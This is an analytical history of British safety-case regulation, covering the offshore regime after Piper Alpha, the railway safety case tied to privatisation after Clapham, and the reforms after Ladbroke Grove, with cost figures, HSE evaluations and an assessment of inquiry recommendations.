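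Lord Cullen published his report on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations. Under these, a new installation would not start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case, and operators of existing installations would submit theirs as soon as practicable. Most regulations would set goals, though some detailed rules would remain. A single regulator, preferably within HSE, would oversee the system.

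Cullen saw a safety case mainly as a way for a company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe. He thought it should also satisfy the regulator, because workers and the public were entitled to that reassurance. Barrell adds that Cullen wanted tough standards for acceptance, which he expected to be one of the main pressures for improvement. The earlier inspections also help explain why he wanted a formal decision. Occidental believed that its permit system worked, and the department had visited twice without discovering that it did not. If the regulator had to accept the evidence before the platform could run, both the regulator and the company would have to examine it properly.

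Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, and that a lack of independence was not his reason for recommending the move to HSE. The move gave the union members of the Burgoyne committee the regulator they had wanted, though Cullen did not recommend it for the reason they had given.

Wakeham accepted all 106 recommendations on the day of publication. The government had already committed itself to implementing whatever safety measures Cullen recommended, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* (1990). That promise left ministers little room to choose something weaker, as they had done after Flixborough.

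### What the oil companies wanted

The industry did not oppose the main reforms. In March 1990, eight months before Cullen reported, the UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), which represented 36 companies, proposed two of them to his inquiry. The first was to replace the four bodies that regulated offshore safety with a single authority that had the power to shut down an installation. The second was for operators to carry out formal safety assessments and satisfy the authority that their installations were as safe as practical and posed no intolerable risk.

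UKOOA had practical reasons for this. It argued that one set of detailed rules could not suit all of the roughly 150 platforms in British waters, which ranged from small gas producers in shallow water to giant oil platforms in deep water. A system based on each company's own assessment would give its members more freedom over how to meet the standard. They would also deal with only one regulator. After the worst offshore accident in history, they could be fairly sure that tighter control was coming whatever they said.

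They had also begun spending on safety measures, which UKOOA estimated would cost its members £750 million between the disaster and the end of 1990, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990). The association welcomed the Cullen report as a blueprint for the future. Its support made the reform much easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the industry would have asked for the same system without a disaster, because the industry made these proposals to the inquiry into Piper Alpha.

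### Building the new regime

Offshore safety moved to HSE in April 1991, and ministerial responsibility passed from the energy secretary to the employment secretary. The new Offshore Safety Division needed far more people than it inherited. Barrell gives these figures for its growth:

| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 100 in April 1991 | 226 in April 1992, with a target of about 400 by April 1994 |
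| Annual budget | £13 million in 1990/91 | £35 million planned for 1994/95 |

The 226 staff in 1992 included 108 inspectors, as well as scientists, technical specialists and people working on policy. HSE needed specialists who could follow the detailed engineering arguments it had to accept or reject, and it was running repeated recruitment campaigns to find them.

For its first year the division enforced offshore law only as an agent of the Employment Department. The Offshore Safety Act, passed in March 1992, let HSE enforce offshore law in its own right. It also brought the older offshore law under the 1974 Act. A second Act passed that month protected workers' safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. The protection mattered because workers who fear dismissal may not report faults, and Occidental's managers had taken silence as a sign that all was well.

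HSC published draft safety case regulations in February 1992 and received more than 100 responses. Ministers made the final regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993. The transition then ran as follows, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995):

- By 30 November 1993, operators and owners had to submit a safety case for every existing installation. HSE received all 216 on time.
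- During the next two years, installations could continue working while HSE assessed their cases.
- After 30 November 1995, it would be unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted case.

This timetable put pressure on HSE as well as on the companies. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 cases and was behind its own plan. It had eight months to decide more than 100 others, and if it missed the deadline, working platforms might have to stop production. A regulator has a reason to be thorough because it will share the blame if a platform it accepted burns, but a deadline like this also gives it a reason to accept cases.

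HSE's assessors raised their concerns with companies in written notes. By March 1995 they had issued 13 notes on matters that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case, and 575 on matters that might prevent acceptance. For instance, they questioned whether the crew of one drilling rig could reach the lifeboats at the stern during a fire, and the owner agreed to shield the route from heat. Another owner failed to show that the risks on its rig were tolerable and would not commit to improvements. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

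Operators of new installations had to submit a safety case during the design stage, when changes are cheaper, but some of the first 13 came too late for HSE to have much influence. Early cases tend to lack detail because designers have not settled it yet, and by the time they can write a detailed case, they have already made the important choices. HSE was still discussing this problem with the industry in 1995. New versions of the regulations followed in 2005 and 2015, and the 2005 version kept the acceptance requirement.

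### The dispute over acceptance

During the 1992 consultation, some respondents objected that requiring formal acceptance went further than CIMAH. They had a point, since a chemical site on land did not need acceptance even if it held as much flammable material as a platform.

Barrell replied that they had misunderstood what Cullen intended. Cullen's eighth and ninth recommendations explicitly required each case to be accepted by the regulator. An offshore safety case also had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate, whereas a CIMAH report only had to give certain information.

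Barrell's stronger argument for requiring the regulator to accept each safety case is that offshore workers are unusually exposed. On Piper Alpha, the crew slept on the same structure as the gas plant, and a leak of about 30 kg cut them off from every planned way of leaving. A regulator that waits for signs of trouble on a platform may get no chance to act on them. Barrell also argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and not rule on it. That argument is not decisive, because a regulator can read a demonstration, challenge the weak parts and use its ordinary enforcement powers if the answers are poor, without formally approving every case. HSE already worked in roughly this way on land.

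Acceptance was also easier to manage offshore. HSE had 216 existing installations to assess, whereas Barrell had expected about 1,250 chemical sites to write safety reports under CIMAH. The government was willing to pay for the extra staff, and a judge had explicitly recommended acceptance, while the expert committee after Flixborough had proposed a weaker system. These differences probably explain the stricter outcome better than the size of the disaster alone.

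Companies also complained that the draft rules on temporary refuges were modelled too closely on large platforms like Piper Alpha, and that HSE relied too heavily on calculated probabilities of accidents. HSE was flexible about refuges and agreed that the calculations should support engineering judgement rather than replace it, but it still insisted that safety cases needed its acceptance.

### What HSE's evaluation found

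HSE planned to evaluate the regulations about two years after the transition ended. HSC did not want to wait that long, so an interim evaluation appeared in 1995. HSE carried out two of the evaluation's five studies, one on how companies had complied and one on how risk had changed. Outside researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers and studied costs, partly because people would speak more frankly to them than to HSE.

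Between February and April 1995 the researchers interviewed 78 managers, most of them from 16 oil companies and five drilling companies. Most managers supported the safety case and said it had made them think more systematically about risk. Drilling companies were less convinced, because the rules followed a fire on a production platform and seemed to them less relevant to drilling. Many managers found the process bureaucratic and inflexible. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the survey may have missed some of those that struggled most with the paperwork.

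The researchers put the total cost of the new safety measures after Piper Alpha at £2.3–2.6 billion by the end of 1995, in 1995 prices. They attributed about £1.2–1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, near the bottom of the range that HSE had forecast. The 19 companies with usable figures spent £971 million from 1992 to 1995. Most of this, £780 million, went on changes to the installations, including £202 million for temporary refuges, and about £135 million went on preparing the cases. The companies could quantify less than £20 million of financial benefits. HSE had expected benefits of £2.6–4.6 billion over 15 years, but mostly in the later years, so the low early figure does not show that the forecast was wrong.

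The workforce survey collected 1,102 questionnaires, mainly from people waiting at heliports to fly offshore. Some 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of HSE instructions to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. The workforce's confidence may therefore have come partly from overestimating HSE's role.

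HSE's own study of risk used 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. It calculated expected deaths by multiplying each person's yearly chance of being killed by the number of people exposed. For example, one steel platform from 1978 had 214 people aboard at a time, or 428 counting those on leave. Its operator put the risk at 2.2 deaths a year per thousand people, which implies 0.94 deaths a year. After the improvements, the predicted risk was 0.52 per thousand, or 0.22 deaths a year. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from about 4 a year to 1.19, or by roughly 70 per cent.

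These were operators' predictions about their own installations, and some of the work was still unfinished. HSE chose the 13 cases because they had suitable data, so they were not a random sample. The starting figure looks high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so the same risk everywhere would mean around 50 deaths a year, equivalent to another Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either the operators' estimates were pessimistic or the sample included unusually dangerous platforms. HSE argued that comparing risk before and after should cancel out many of the errors, which is reasonable if the operators used the same assumptions both times.

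The regulations' share of the improvement is harder to establish. Companies had begun making changes before 1992, some out of shock at the disaster and some because they expected Cullen to require them. HSE's assessments had a modest direct effect. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 per cent of its notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest to clarification or extra information. HSE believed that companies prepared better cases because they knew someone would check them, though it could not measure this. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the predicted fall in deaths, and their owners were already rebuilding them, partly for commercial reasons.

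## Clapham, 1988, and the railway safety case that came from privatisation

Five months after the Piper Alpha fire, three trains collided near Clapham Junction in south London, killing 35 people. Just over five years later, new regulations required railway companies to have an accepted safety case before they ran trains. The government introduced this requirement because it was about to divide the national railway among many companies. Piper Alpha had led to safety cases in the oil industry, but the inquiry into Clapham did not ask for them on the railways.

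### A loose wire and a false signal

The day after the collision, the transport secretary asked Anthony Hidden, a senior barrister, to investigate. Hidden heard 122 witnesses over 56 days. His report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), traces the crash to one old wire in a signalling circuit.

To keep trains apart, engineers divide a line into sections and put a signal at the start of each. While a section is empty, an electric current in the rails keeps a switch called a relay closed. When a train enters, its wheels short out the current, the relay opens and the signal turns red. A loss of power also opens the relay, so most faults stop trains.

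British Rail, the state-owned national railway, was replacing the signalling around Waterloo station, most of which dated from about 1936. On Sunday 27 November 1988 a senior technician, Brian Hemingway, rewired the circuit for a new signal just outside Clapham Junction. He should have disconnected an old wire at both ends, but he left one end attached and did not cut back the other end, insulate it or tie it out of the way.

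The mistake did no harm for two weeks. Then, on Sunday 11 December, Hemingway changed a neighbouring relay and disturbed the old wire, which touched its former terminal. Current could now bypass the relay and reach the signal even when a train was in the section.

At about ten past eight the next morning, the driver of a train from Basingstoke saw the signal turn red just as he reached it. He stopped further along to report this by telephone, as the rules required. His train was standing in the section, but the signal behind it allowed the next train to proceed. That train, a crowded one from Poole, came round a bend into the cutting and hit the back of the Basingstoke train, then swung to the right and struck an empty train coming the other way. Everyone who died was in the first two coaches of the Poole train. Nearly 500 people were injured, 69 of them seriously.

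### Hours, supervision and testing

Hemingway accepted responsibility without making excuses, but Hidden thought British Rail shared the blame. Hemingway had taken one day off in the 13 weeks before the accident. Hidden thought this schedule had dulled Hemingway's concentration without physically exhausting him, so that after an interruption he wrongly believed he had finished the job. Managers knew about this kind of overtime, and their timetable for the Waterloo scheme left no spare weekend between July 1988 and August 1989.

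Hemingway had long left old wires in place, and Derek Bumstead had supervised him for twelve years without correcting this. On the day of the rewiring, Bumstead was working on the track with another group and never entered the relay room. Another manager had seen loose wires hanging in the same room in June 1988, but said nothing because he thought this was how the staff worked.

A proper test would still have caught the mistake. British Rail's 1987 testing instruction called for a wire count, in which someone compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number that should be there. Good practice was for someone other than the installer to do it. Nobody did a wire count that Sunday. Many of the people in important testing jobs thought the instruction was not yet in force. The engineer appointed to improve testing across the region did not understand why the count mattered, and he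 had not trained any testers in nearly two years.

Poor testing had already caused five signalling failures a year on British Rail's Southern Region from 1985 to 1987. These failures left the system less safe, rather than stopping trains. Managers identified the problem after several failures in November 1985 and ordered new instructions and training, but did not check whether either had taken effect.

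Hidden imagined an outsider reading British Rail's instructions a month before the crash and concluding that the work was safe. "The appearance was not the reality", he wrote. This weakens the argument that a safety case would have prevented the accident, because a regulator reading one is in much the same position as that outsider. British Rail could have submitted its testing instruction as evidence of good practice. A safety case would have helped only if somebody had also gone to the relay room to check whether staff followed the instruction.

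### What Hidden recommended

Most of Hidden's 93 recommendations dealt with how British Rail and the emergency services operated. He wanted British Rail to cut back old wires, count wires independently, train its testers, monitor overtime and have outsiders audit its safety work. He also asked for radios in drivers' cabs and research into stronger coaches. Many other recommendations covered the rescue, including the telephone lines hospitals use in a major emergency.

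None of the recommendations asked for a safety case or a licence to run a railway. The closest was recommendation 59, which would have extended an Act of 1933 so that the transport secretary had to approve new types of rolling stock before British Rail used them. This would have been a form of licensing for trains, but would not have required British Rail to show that it could operate them safely.

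Hidden saw weaknesses in the law. The penalty for failing to submit new works for approval was only £20 a day, and he doubted that section 3 of the 1974 Act could force a railway to install particular equipment to protect passengers. He also wanted British Rail to report dangerous signal failures to the government's Railway Inspectorate even when nobody had been hurt. He proposed strengthening the existing system of inspection and approval.

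Hidden's report came out in November 1989, a year before Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the oil industry, and it concerned a single organisation that ran both the track and the trains. Hidden may not have considered safety cases, so the fact that he didn't recommend them is poor evidence that he would have opposed them, but it does mean that the idea did not come from his inquiry.

### Automatic train protection

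One of Hidden's most expensive recommendations was automatic train protection (ATP), which addressed the danger of drivers passing red signals. This happened about 800 times a year, though it had not caused the Clapham crash. The existing warning system in the cab sounded the same horn for a yellow signal as for a red one, and a driver could cancel the warning and carry on. ATP would use the train's speed, weight and braking power, and information about the line ahead, to stop a train that was about to pass a red signal. The latest versions also prevented speeding. But ATP took its information from the signalling system, so at Clapham it would have repeated the false signal.

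British Rail had considered two designs. One sent information to the train continuously and would cost about £380 million for the whole network. The other used beacons at intervals along the track and would cost about £140 million if fitted only to the busier lines, which carried some 80 per cent of passenger miles. British Rail chose the cheaper design and approved trials on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line. Hidden accepted this choice and recommended that British Rail finish the work within five years of selecting a system, which he expected to mean 1996 or 1997.

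He worried that "the urgency may be lost" if no serious accident that ATP could have prevented occurred in the meantime. He was thinking of the existing warning system, which British Rail had promised to install within days of a crash at Harrow in 1952 that killed more than 112 people. British Rail had still not installed it everywhere in 1989.

British Rail was studying the value of ATP by October 1993, when board member David Rayner gave a paper on its benefits at a railway safety conference in Angers, France. The International Railway Safety Council's *Index of 1993 Conference Papers* (1993) also lists a paper by Rayner and his colleague David Maidment on how public attitudes to risk should affect the "value of life", the amount worth spending to prevent one expected death. By the mid-1990s British Rail and ministers had judged that fitting ATP across the network would cost too much for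 the number of deaths it would prevent.

A rough calculation helps to explain that judgement. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* puts fatal accidents from trains passing red signals at fewer than one every two years. If the full £380 million system had lasted 25 years and prevented all of them, it would have prevented at most 12 or so, at more than £30 million each. The £140 million scheme might have prevented up to ten, at £14 million or more each. These figures use the 1989 estimates and leave out maintenance. Whether the price was too high depends on how many people would have died in each crash, and a single collision between crowded trains can kill dozens.

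In November 1995 John Watts, a transport minister, said in Hansard that the railway handled inquiry recommendations according to the principles of the 1974 Act, reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable after taking account of costs and safety benefits. He said Hidden's recommendations to British Rail had all been implemented, were continuing, or had "alternative actions in hand". This test is meant to favour safety, but it still allowed the railway to drop an inquiry's recommendation because of its cost. Trains later passed red signals and crashed at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, as Brightmine notes, leading to another inquiry into train protection.

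### Privatisation divides the railway

The proposal for railway safety cases came out of the government's plan to privatise British Rail. One company, Railtrack, would control the track and signals, while other companies ran the trains and contractors did more of the maintenance. The plan eventually split British Rail into about 100 organisations. Britain chose to go much further than a 1991 European directive required. The directive required railways to keep separate accounts for track and trains but let each country decide whether to put them in separate organisations, according to a French railway official's paper in the International Railway Safety Council volume.

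Splitting up the railway created a new safety problem. In 1988 the technician who wired the signal, the supervisor who should have checked his work and the driver who relied on the signal all worked for British Rail. After privatisation, a contractor might do the wiring, Railtrack would control the signal and a third company would employ the driver. Each could do its own job reasonably well and still misunderstand what the others were doing. Engineers use the term "interfaces" for the points where one organisation's work affects another's.

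A paper on the safety implications of privatising British Rail circulated within HSC in 1991, according to its National Archives catalogue entry (*Privatisation of British Rail*, 1991). In July 1992, the transport minister Roger Freeman said the government was asking HSC to study the safety implications of its proposals and make detailed recommendations (Hansard, 1992). He gave privatisation as the reason for the study and did not mention Clapham.

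HSC's chairman, Sir John Cullen (not the judge of the same surname), warned potential rail contractors that there could be more accidents, and worse ones, without tight controls. The Independent reported his concern that companies with little or no experience of running a railway might enter the industry.

HSC's January 1993 report, *Ensuring Safety on Britain's Railways*, proposed safety cases because control of the railway would no longer rest with one organisation. Lord Cullen gave the same explanation in his 2001 report on Ladbroke Grove, calling the complexity of the interfaces the primary justification for the regime.

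Ministers adopted HSC's proposals quickly and, according to the preamble to *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* (1994), "without modifications". As with the offshore regulations, the main legal power came from section 15 of the 1974 Act. The regulations took effect on 28 February 1994, about a month before Railtrack took over the track.

### How the cascade worked

The 1994 regulations made Railtrack responsible for judging the companies that used its track, an arrangement that became known as the "cascade". It worked in this order:

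1. Railtrack wrote a safety case for the track and signals and submitted it to HSE. It could not let anyone run trains on its lines until HSE had accepted the case.
2. Each train company wrote its own safety case and submitted it to Railtrack. Railtrack could not accept any company's case before HSE had accepted its own.
3. The train company could start running at least 28 days after Railtrack accepted its case. It also had to agree in writing to follow Railtrack's reasonable requests on matters affecting Railtrack's safety duties.

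Railtrack had to tell HSE whenever it received a case and send HSE a copy of each one it accepted, but HSE did not have to accept the train companies' cases. For stations, Railtrack accepted some cases and HSE accepted others.

HSE and Railtrack also applied different tests. HSE accepted a case if it was "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the train company's arrangements, combined with the others it had accepted, would allow Railtrack to meet its own safety duties. For example, Railtrack would need to know how a company trained its drivers to respond to signals, since a driver who missed one could hit another company's train. It had less reason to examine a risk that affected only the company's own staff.

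This arrangement had some logic. Railtrack knew which trains used each line and what its signals could do, and it was the only company that could see how all the operators' plans fitted together. HSE would have needed many more staff to gain the same knowledge. But the train companies were also Railtrack's customers, so a refusal on safety grounds could lose it business. According to Hansard (1996), Railtrack's licence to run the network also made the safety purpose of the industry's technical standards "subject to the need to promote business planning, efficiency, economy and competition".

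If Railtrack refused a train company's safety case or took unreasonably long over it, the regulations let the company submit the case to the transport secretary, who had to consider any advice from HSC. This gave new companies some protection against being unfairly shut out, but nobody had a similar right to challenge Railtrack for accepting a weak case.

As under the offshore rules, a company that departed from its accepted safety case committed a criminal offence. It had a defence if it could prove that the written procedure would have been unsafe in the circumstances and that there had been no time to revise it. Companies had to review their cases thoroughly at least every three years and get acceptance for any material change. They also had to keep audit reports for three years and record what they had done in response.

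In May 1994 Freeman told MPs that Railtrack had "operational responsibility" for the new safety regime, according to Hansard's *Railway safety*. The cascade lasted until after Ladbroke Grove, when HSE became legally responsible for accepting the train companies' safety cases.

### How much was due to Clapham

The evidence points to privatisation, rather than Clapham, as the origin of the railway safety case. Hidden had not asked for one, and HSC proposed it more than three years after his report was published. Ministers commissioned HSC's study because of privatisation, and the system that followed was built around the relationship between Railtrack and the train companies. British Rail had controlled both the track and the trains, so a cascade would have made little sense within it. Its accident rates had also been falling for decades, so the law was not a response to a worsening safety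 record.

HSC might eventually have asked an undivided British Rail for a safety case. It had just introduced safety cases offshore, after Piper Alpha, and the railway regulations borrowed the same basic approach. Privatisation explains why the railways got a safety case law in 1994, but a disaster in another industry had helped make the idea available. The railway is therefore a useful but imperfect counterexample to the claim that licensing only follows disasters.

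Clapham may still have made the law easier to introduce. People remembered the crash when the government announced its plans, so ministers might have found it hard to dismiss a warning from HSC that privatisation could cause more accidents. But HSC's reasoning about divided control did not depend on the crash.

Hidden's findings also gave British Rail a strong reason to improve its safety management. He had endorsed its plans for outside consultants to review its management, and he wanted independent audits too. Rayner and Maidment had both given evidence to him. At Angers in 1993, Rayner presented a paper on British Rail's risk management and its use of safety cases. British Rail was therefore getting used to this kind of work before the regulations required it. Part of this effort began before the crash, in January 1988, when British Rail's board adopted a programme to improve quality throughout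 the organisation.

The duties to audit and to follow the safety case could have prevented some of the failures Hidden described, in which managers issued instructions without checking whether anyone obeyed them. But Occidental's managers had made a similar mistake with their permits on Piper Alpha, and the offshore regulations already included a duty to follow the safety case, so it is hard to attribute these features of the railway rules to Clapham in particular.

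Some people later credited Hidden with rules he had not proposed. In 1996 the Labour MP Clare Short asked how Railtrack's contractors would comply with the Hidden recommendations on maximum working hours, according to Hansard. Watts replied that Hidden had set no maximum for maintenance staff. The legal duty to prevent dangerous fatigue came from separate railway regulations in 1994. The story of Hemingway's 13 weeks may well have influenced that duty, but Hidden himself recommended only that British Rail monitor overtime so that nobody worked too much of it.

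## Ladbroke Grove, 1999: a safety case regime fails and is tightened

On 5 October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to Turner (2024), writing for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety. The railways had been under a safety case law for more than five years. HSE had accepted the safety case of Railtrack, which controlled the track and signals, and Railtrack had accepted those of both train companies. After the crash, the government kept the law but removed Railtrack's power to accept train companies' safety cases.

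### A signal that drivers kept passing

A Thames Trains commuter service left Paddington station shortly after eight o'clock, bound for Bedwyn in Wiltshire. Its driver, Michael Hodder, passed signal SN109 at red. The track beyond it led his train into the path of a First Great Western express from Cheltenham. The trains collided almost head-on at a combined speed of about 130 mph, killing both drivers. Diesel from the commuter train caught fire, and one coach of the express burned out.

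The government asked Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, to hold a public inquiry. He divided it into two parts, the first on the crash and the second on how the industry managed and regulated safety. He heard evidence for the first part from May to September 2000, and HSC published the resulting report on 19 June 2001, according to The National Archives' *Health and Safety Executive*.

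Since Hodder was dead, Cullen had to infer why he had not stopped. SN109 stood on a gantry with several other signals, and overhead electrical equipment partly hid it. Its red light was beside the other lights instead of in line with them, and approaching drivers saw it late. That morning a low sun shone on the signals from behind the train. Cullen thought Hodder had probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed.

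Hodder had qualified as a driver about two weeks earlier. Cullen found that Thames Trains had not trained him adequately. Nobody had told him about SN109's history, and his instructor did not think the job included teaching the routes around Paddington.

Hodder was the ninth driver in just over five years to pass SN109 at red, according to Thompsons, a trade union law firm that summarised the second part of the inquiry in 2001. In August 1998 First Great Western's operations and safety director had written to ask Railtrack what it was going to do about the signal. Railtrack had set up several groups to deal with signals passed at red around Paddington, but Cullen called them "disjointed and ineffective". He also found a "lamentable failure" to act on the recommendations of inquiries into two earlier incidents in the area. Railtrack's regional director told him that the culture there had "gone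 seriously adrift over many years".

Cullen declined to blame Hodder. After crashes at Purley in 1989 and Watford in 1996, prosecutors had charged the drivers with manslaughter, although other drivers had previously passed the same signals at red. The railway then made major changes to those signals. In Cullen's view, a signal that drivers repeatedly pass at red is "effectively an unsafe condition", and leaving it unchanged means accepting the danger.

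The government's inspectors had not forced Railtrack to deal with SN109 either. HSE's director general told the inquiry that the Railway Inspectorate had been short of staff, had not pursued problems vigorously enough and had trusted the companies too much.

Safety cases should have helped with both main failures. Railtrack's was supposed to show how it found and controlled dangers on its network, and Thames Trains' was supposed to show that its drivers were competent. Both companies had procedures they could describe. But a regulator reading that Railtrack had groups working on the problem would have had to ask what had happened to a particular signal to learn that the groups achieved little. Hidden had found the same gap between written instructions and daily practice at Clapham, before the railway had safety cases.

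### Southall and the law on train protection

On 19 September 1997, another express on the same main line had passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. Staff had switched off the express's cab warning system after it failed. The express also carried the automatic train protection (ATP) equipment that Hidden had wanted across the network, but this was not switched on. The operator, Great Western Trains, already had an accepted safety case.

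Professor John Uff, a senior barrister and engineer, led the Southall inquiry, but he could not hear most of the evidence until the criminal case against Great Western had finished. The court fined the company £1.5 million in July 1999. Uff had only just begun his main hearings when the Ladbroke Grove crash happened. Because the prosecution had delayed his inquiry, the lessons of Southall came out only after this second crash, in his report of February 2000.

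Ministers made the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 in August of that year, before Uff had reported and two months before Ladbroke Grove. The regulations, which came into force in January 2000, required railway companies to fit train protection by the start of 2004 and set deadlines for withdrawing an old type of carriage that crumpled badly in collisions.

The regulations allowed companies to use a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), where ATP was not reasonably practicable. TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Unlike ATP, it acts only at particular places, so it costs much less but may not stop a very fast train before it reaches danger.

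Ladbroke Grove therefore did not produce the legal requirement for train protection. Maxwell (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove*, also treats the introduction of TPWS as separate from the inquiry's recommendations. Maxwell worked on railway standards after the crash and later led ORR's work on train control. The requirement still followed a series of accidents, including Southall, so it is not an example of safety law made without a disaster. Ladbroke Grove probably made it harder to argue for a delay.

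### Railtrack loses its power to accept safety cases

Soon after the Ladbroke Grove crash, John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, who was also responsible for transport, ordered a review of Railtrack's safety functions. David Rowlands, a senior official in his department, reported in February 2000 and recommended that HSE, rather than Railtrack, accept the train companies' safety cases. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 made this change from 31 December 2000.

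Cullen had finished hearing evidence for the second part of his inquiry only 11 days before that, on 20 December. HSC published his report the following September. He agreed that the Railway Inspectorate, part of HSE, should assess and approve the train companies' cases, but that had already been the law for almost nine months, so his report was not the reason for the reform.

After Piper Alpha, ministers had waited for Cullen's report before creating a new system. They could move faster on the railways because most of the system already existed. The companies were writing safety cases and HSE was assessing Railtrack's. Ministers could transfer the remaining decisions by regulation under section 15 of the 1974 Act.

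Cullen objected to the old arrangement because he did not think a commercial company like Railtrack should set safety standards for other commercial companies or decide whether their safety cases were good enough. Railtrack had a reason to be lenient with its customers, and a company might suspect a commercial motive if Railtrack refused its safety case.

When ministers were planning privatisation, HSE expected Railtrack to stay in the public sector "in the medium term", according to Thompsons' account of Cullen's findings. Railtrack became a commercial company in 1996, two years after the safety case regulations took effect. The arrangement HSC had proposed was easier to defend while the state owned Railtrack, but ministers left it in place after the sale.

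There were still reasonable arguments for letting Railtrack keep the role, besides its detailed knowledge of the network. If it could not refuse a train company's safety case, it might have to give track access to a company whose methods it did not trust. If the decisions were split between Railtrack and HSE, each might also assume that the other had checked how the trains and signals worked together. HSE would also need more expert staff, and Cullen recommended giving the Railway Inspectorate more resources.

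These are good reasons for HSE to consult Railtrack, but Railtrack need not make the final decision. HSE can get information about signals and train movements from Railtrack. It is much harder to stop a company from considering its income when it judges a customer.

The reform did not deal with everything that went wrong at Ladbroke Grove. SN109 belonged to Railtrack, and HSE had been responsible for accepting Railtrack's safety case since 1994, so an independent regulator had already accepted the case that covered the signal. Having HSE assess and accept the train companies' cases too might have led to closer scrutiny of Thames Trains' driver training, but it would not by itself have made anyone move or redesign SN109.

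Four people died at Hatfield in October 2000 when a poorly maintained rail broke under an express train. Railtrack was responsible for the track, so this failure also happened under a safety case that HSE had accepted. Independent approval of a safety case removes a conflict of interest, but it does not ensure that anyone finds a dangerous signal or a cracked rail.

### Complaints about the safety cases themselves

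Critics told the inquiry that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that consultants often wrote them, and that companies produced them to satisfy the regulations. If these complaints were right, a company could get its case accepted without thinking much about its own dangers, which would defeat Cullen's main purpose for safety cases after Piper Alpha.

A small train company can reasonably hire a consultant, since it may not employ anyone who can calculate the risk of a collision. But the arrangement fails when managers sign a document they do not understand, or when drivers and instructors never hear about it. At Thames Trains, a well-written chapter on driver training would have achieved little if the instructors did not know what they were supposed to teach under it.

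Cullen kept the safety case despite these complaints. His wider findings suggest how he thought companies should use it better. He heard that a high proportion of accidents and near misses followed unsafe actions caused by weaknesses in safety management. He wanted leaders to explain their safety goals and listen to the workforce, so that employees felt they had something worthwhile to contribute. For example, a driver who has nearly passed signal SN109 at red may know more about it than the consultant who writes the company's risk assessment.

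He also warned that meeting the industry's technical standards was not enough. The standards were an important way to control risk, but the companies also had to assess their own risks under general safety law, because a company could meet every written standard and still miss a danger on its own route.

None of this made safety cases less bureaucratic. A regulator needs written evidence, and companies that fear rejection often write more than they need to. Offshore managers had also complained about the bureaucracy, so it is not peculiar to the railways. It is a drawback to weigh against the extra scrutiny.

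### An independent investigator and a standards body

The second part of Cullen's report made 74 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Ministers had also responded to the first part on the day it came out (Hansard, 2001).

One of the main recommendations was for a separate body to investigate rail accidents. The Railway Inspectorate had been investigating them while also regulating the companies, so an inspector might have to decide whether colleagues had missed the danger, as they had at SN109. The new body would investigate serious accidents and near misses, while the industry would look into less serious incidents. It would not be able to prosecute, and that power would remain with the police and HSE. Witnesses may speak more openly to an investigator who is not trying to convict them. Relying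 on criminal cases to establish the facts could also cause delay, as it had after Southall.

Parliament provided for the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in a 2003 Act, and the Branch started work in 2005. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, formed in 2003, took over the industry's technical standards. Turner describes the result as a three-way system in which separate organisations set standards, investigate accidents and regulate the companies.

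The standards body began as a department of Railtrack. Maxwell joined it shortly after the crash and rewrote the standard on signal sighting, which covers whether a driver can see and understand a signal in time. Ten recommendations in the first part of Cullen's report concerned signal sighting, and seven of them called for specific changes to the standard. One change was to assess when drivers might need extra time to read a signal. Cullen allowed six months for the work.

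The changes were not entirely popular, because paying more attention to drivers' needs made signalling projects more expensive, but the industry approved the new standard within the six months. Maxwell then travelled the country training people to use it, and revised it again after hearing their comments. The second version let the committees that assess signals use some judgement instead of following fixed rules in every case. This work dealt more directly with the danger at SN109 than the transfer of safety cases to HSE did.

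Cullen also wanted a national licensing system for drivers and signallers, and accreditation for contractors and for suppliers of safety-critical equipment. Progress on these was slower. Britain did not introduce statutory licences for train drivers until 2010, when it did so to implement a European directive. As with the Burgoyne report on offshore safety, the government accepted recommendations but was slow to act on them.

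Railtrack collapsed before most of the reforms were carried out. The government put it into administration, a form of insolvency, about two weeks after the second part of the report came out. Cullen had not recommended this, because the railway's ownership was outside his remit. Thompsons, who were critical of privatisation, link the decision to Hatfield and the rising cost of rebuilding the West Coast main line. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002. This ended Railtrack's commercial interest in its customers, but the train companies' safety cases stayed with HSE.

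### From safety cases to safety certificates

HSE later commissioned a study of the whole system, *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*. It covered how the regulations and their later amendments affected rail safety and the companies from 1994 onwards, with the position before 1994 as a comparison.

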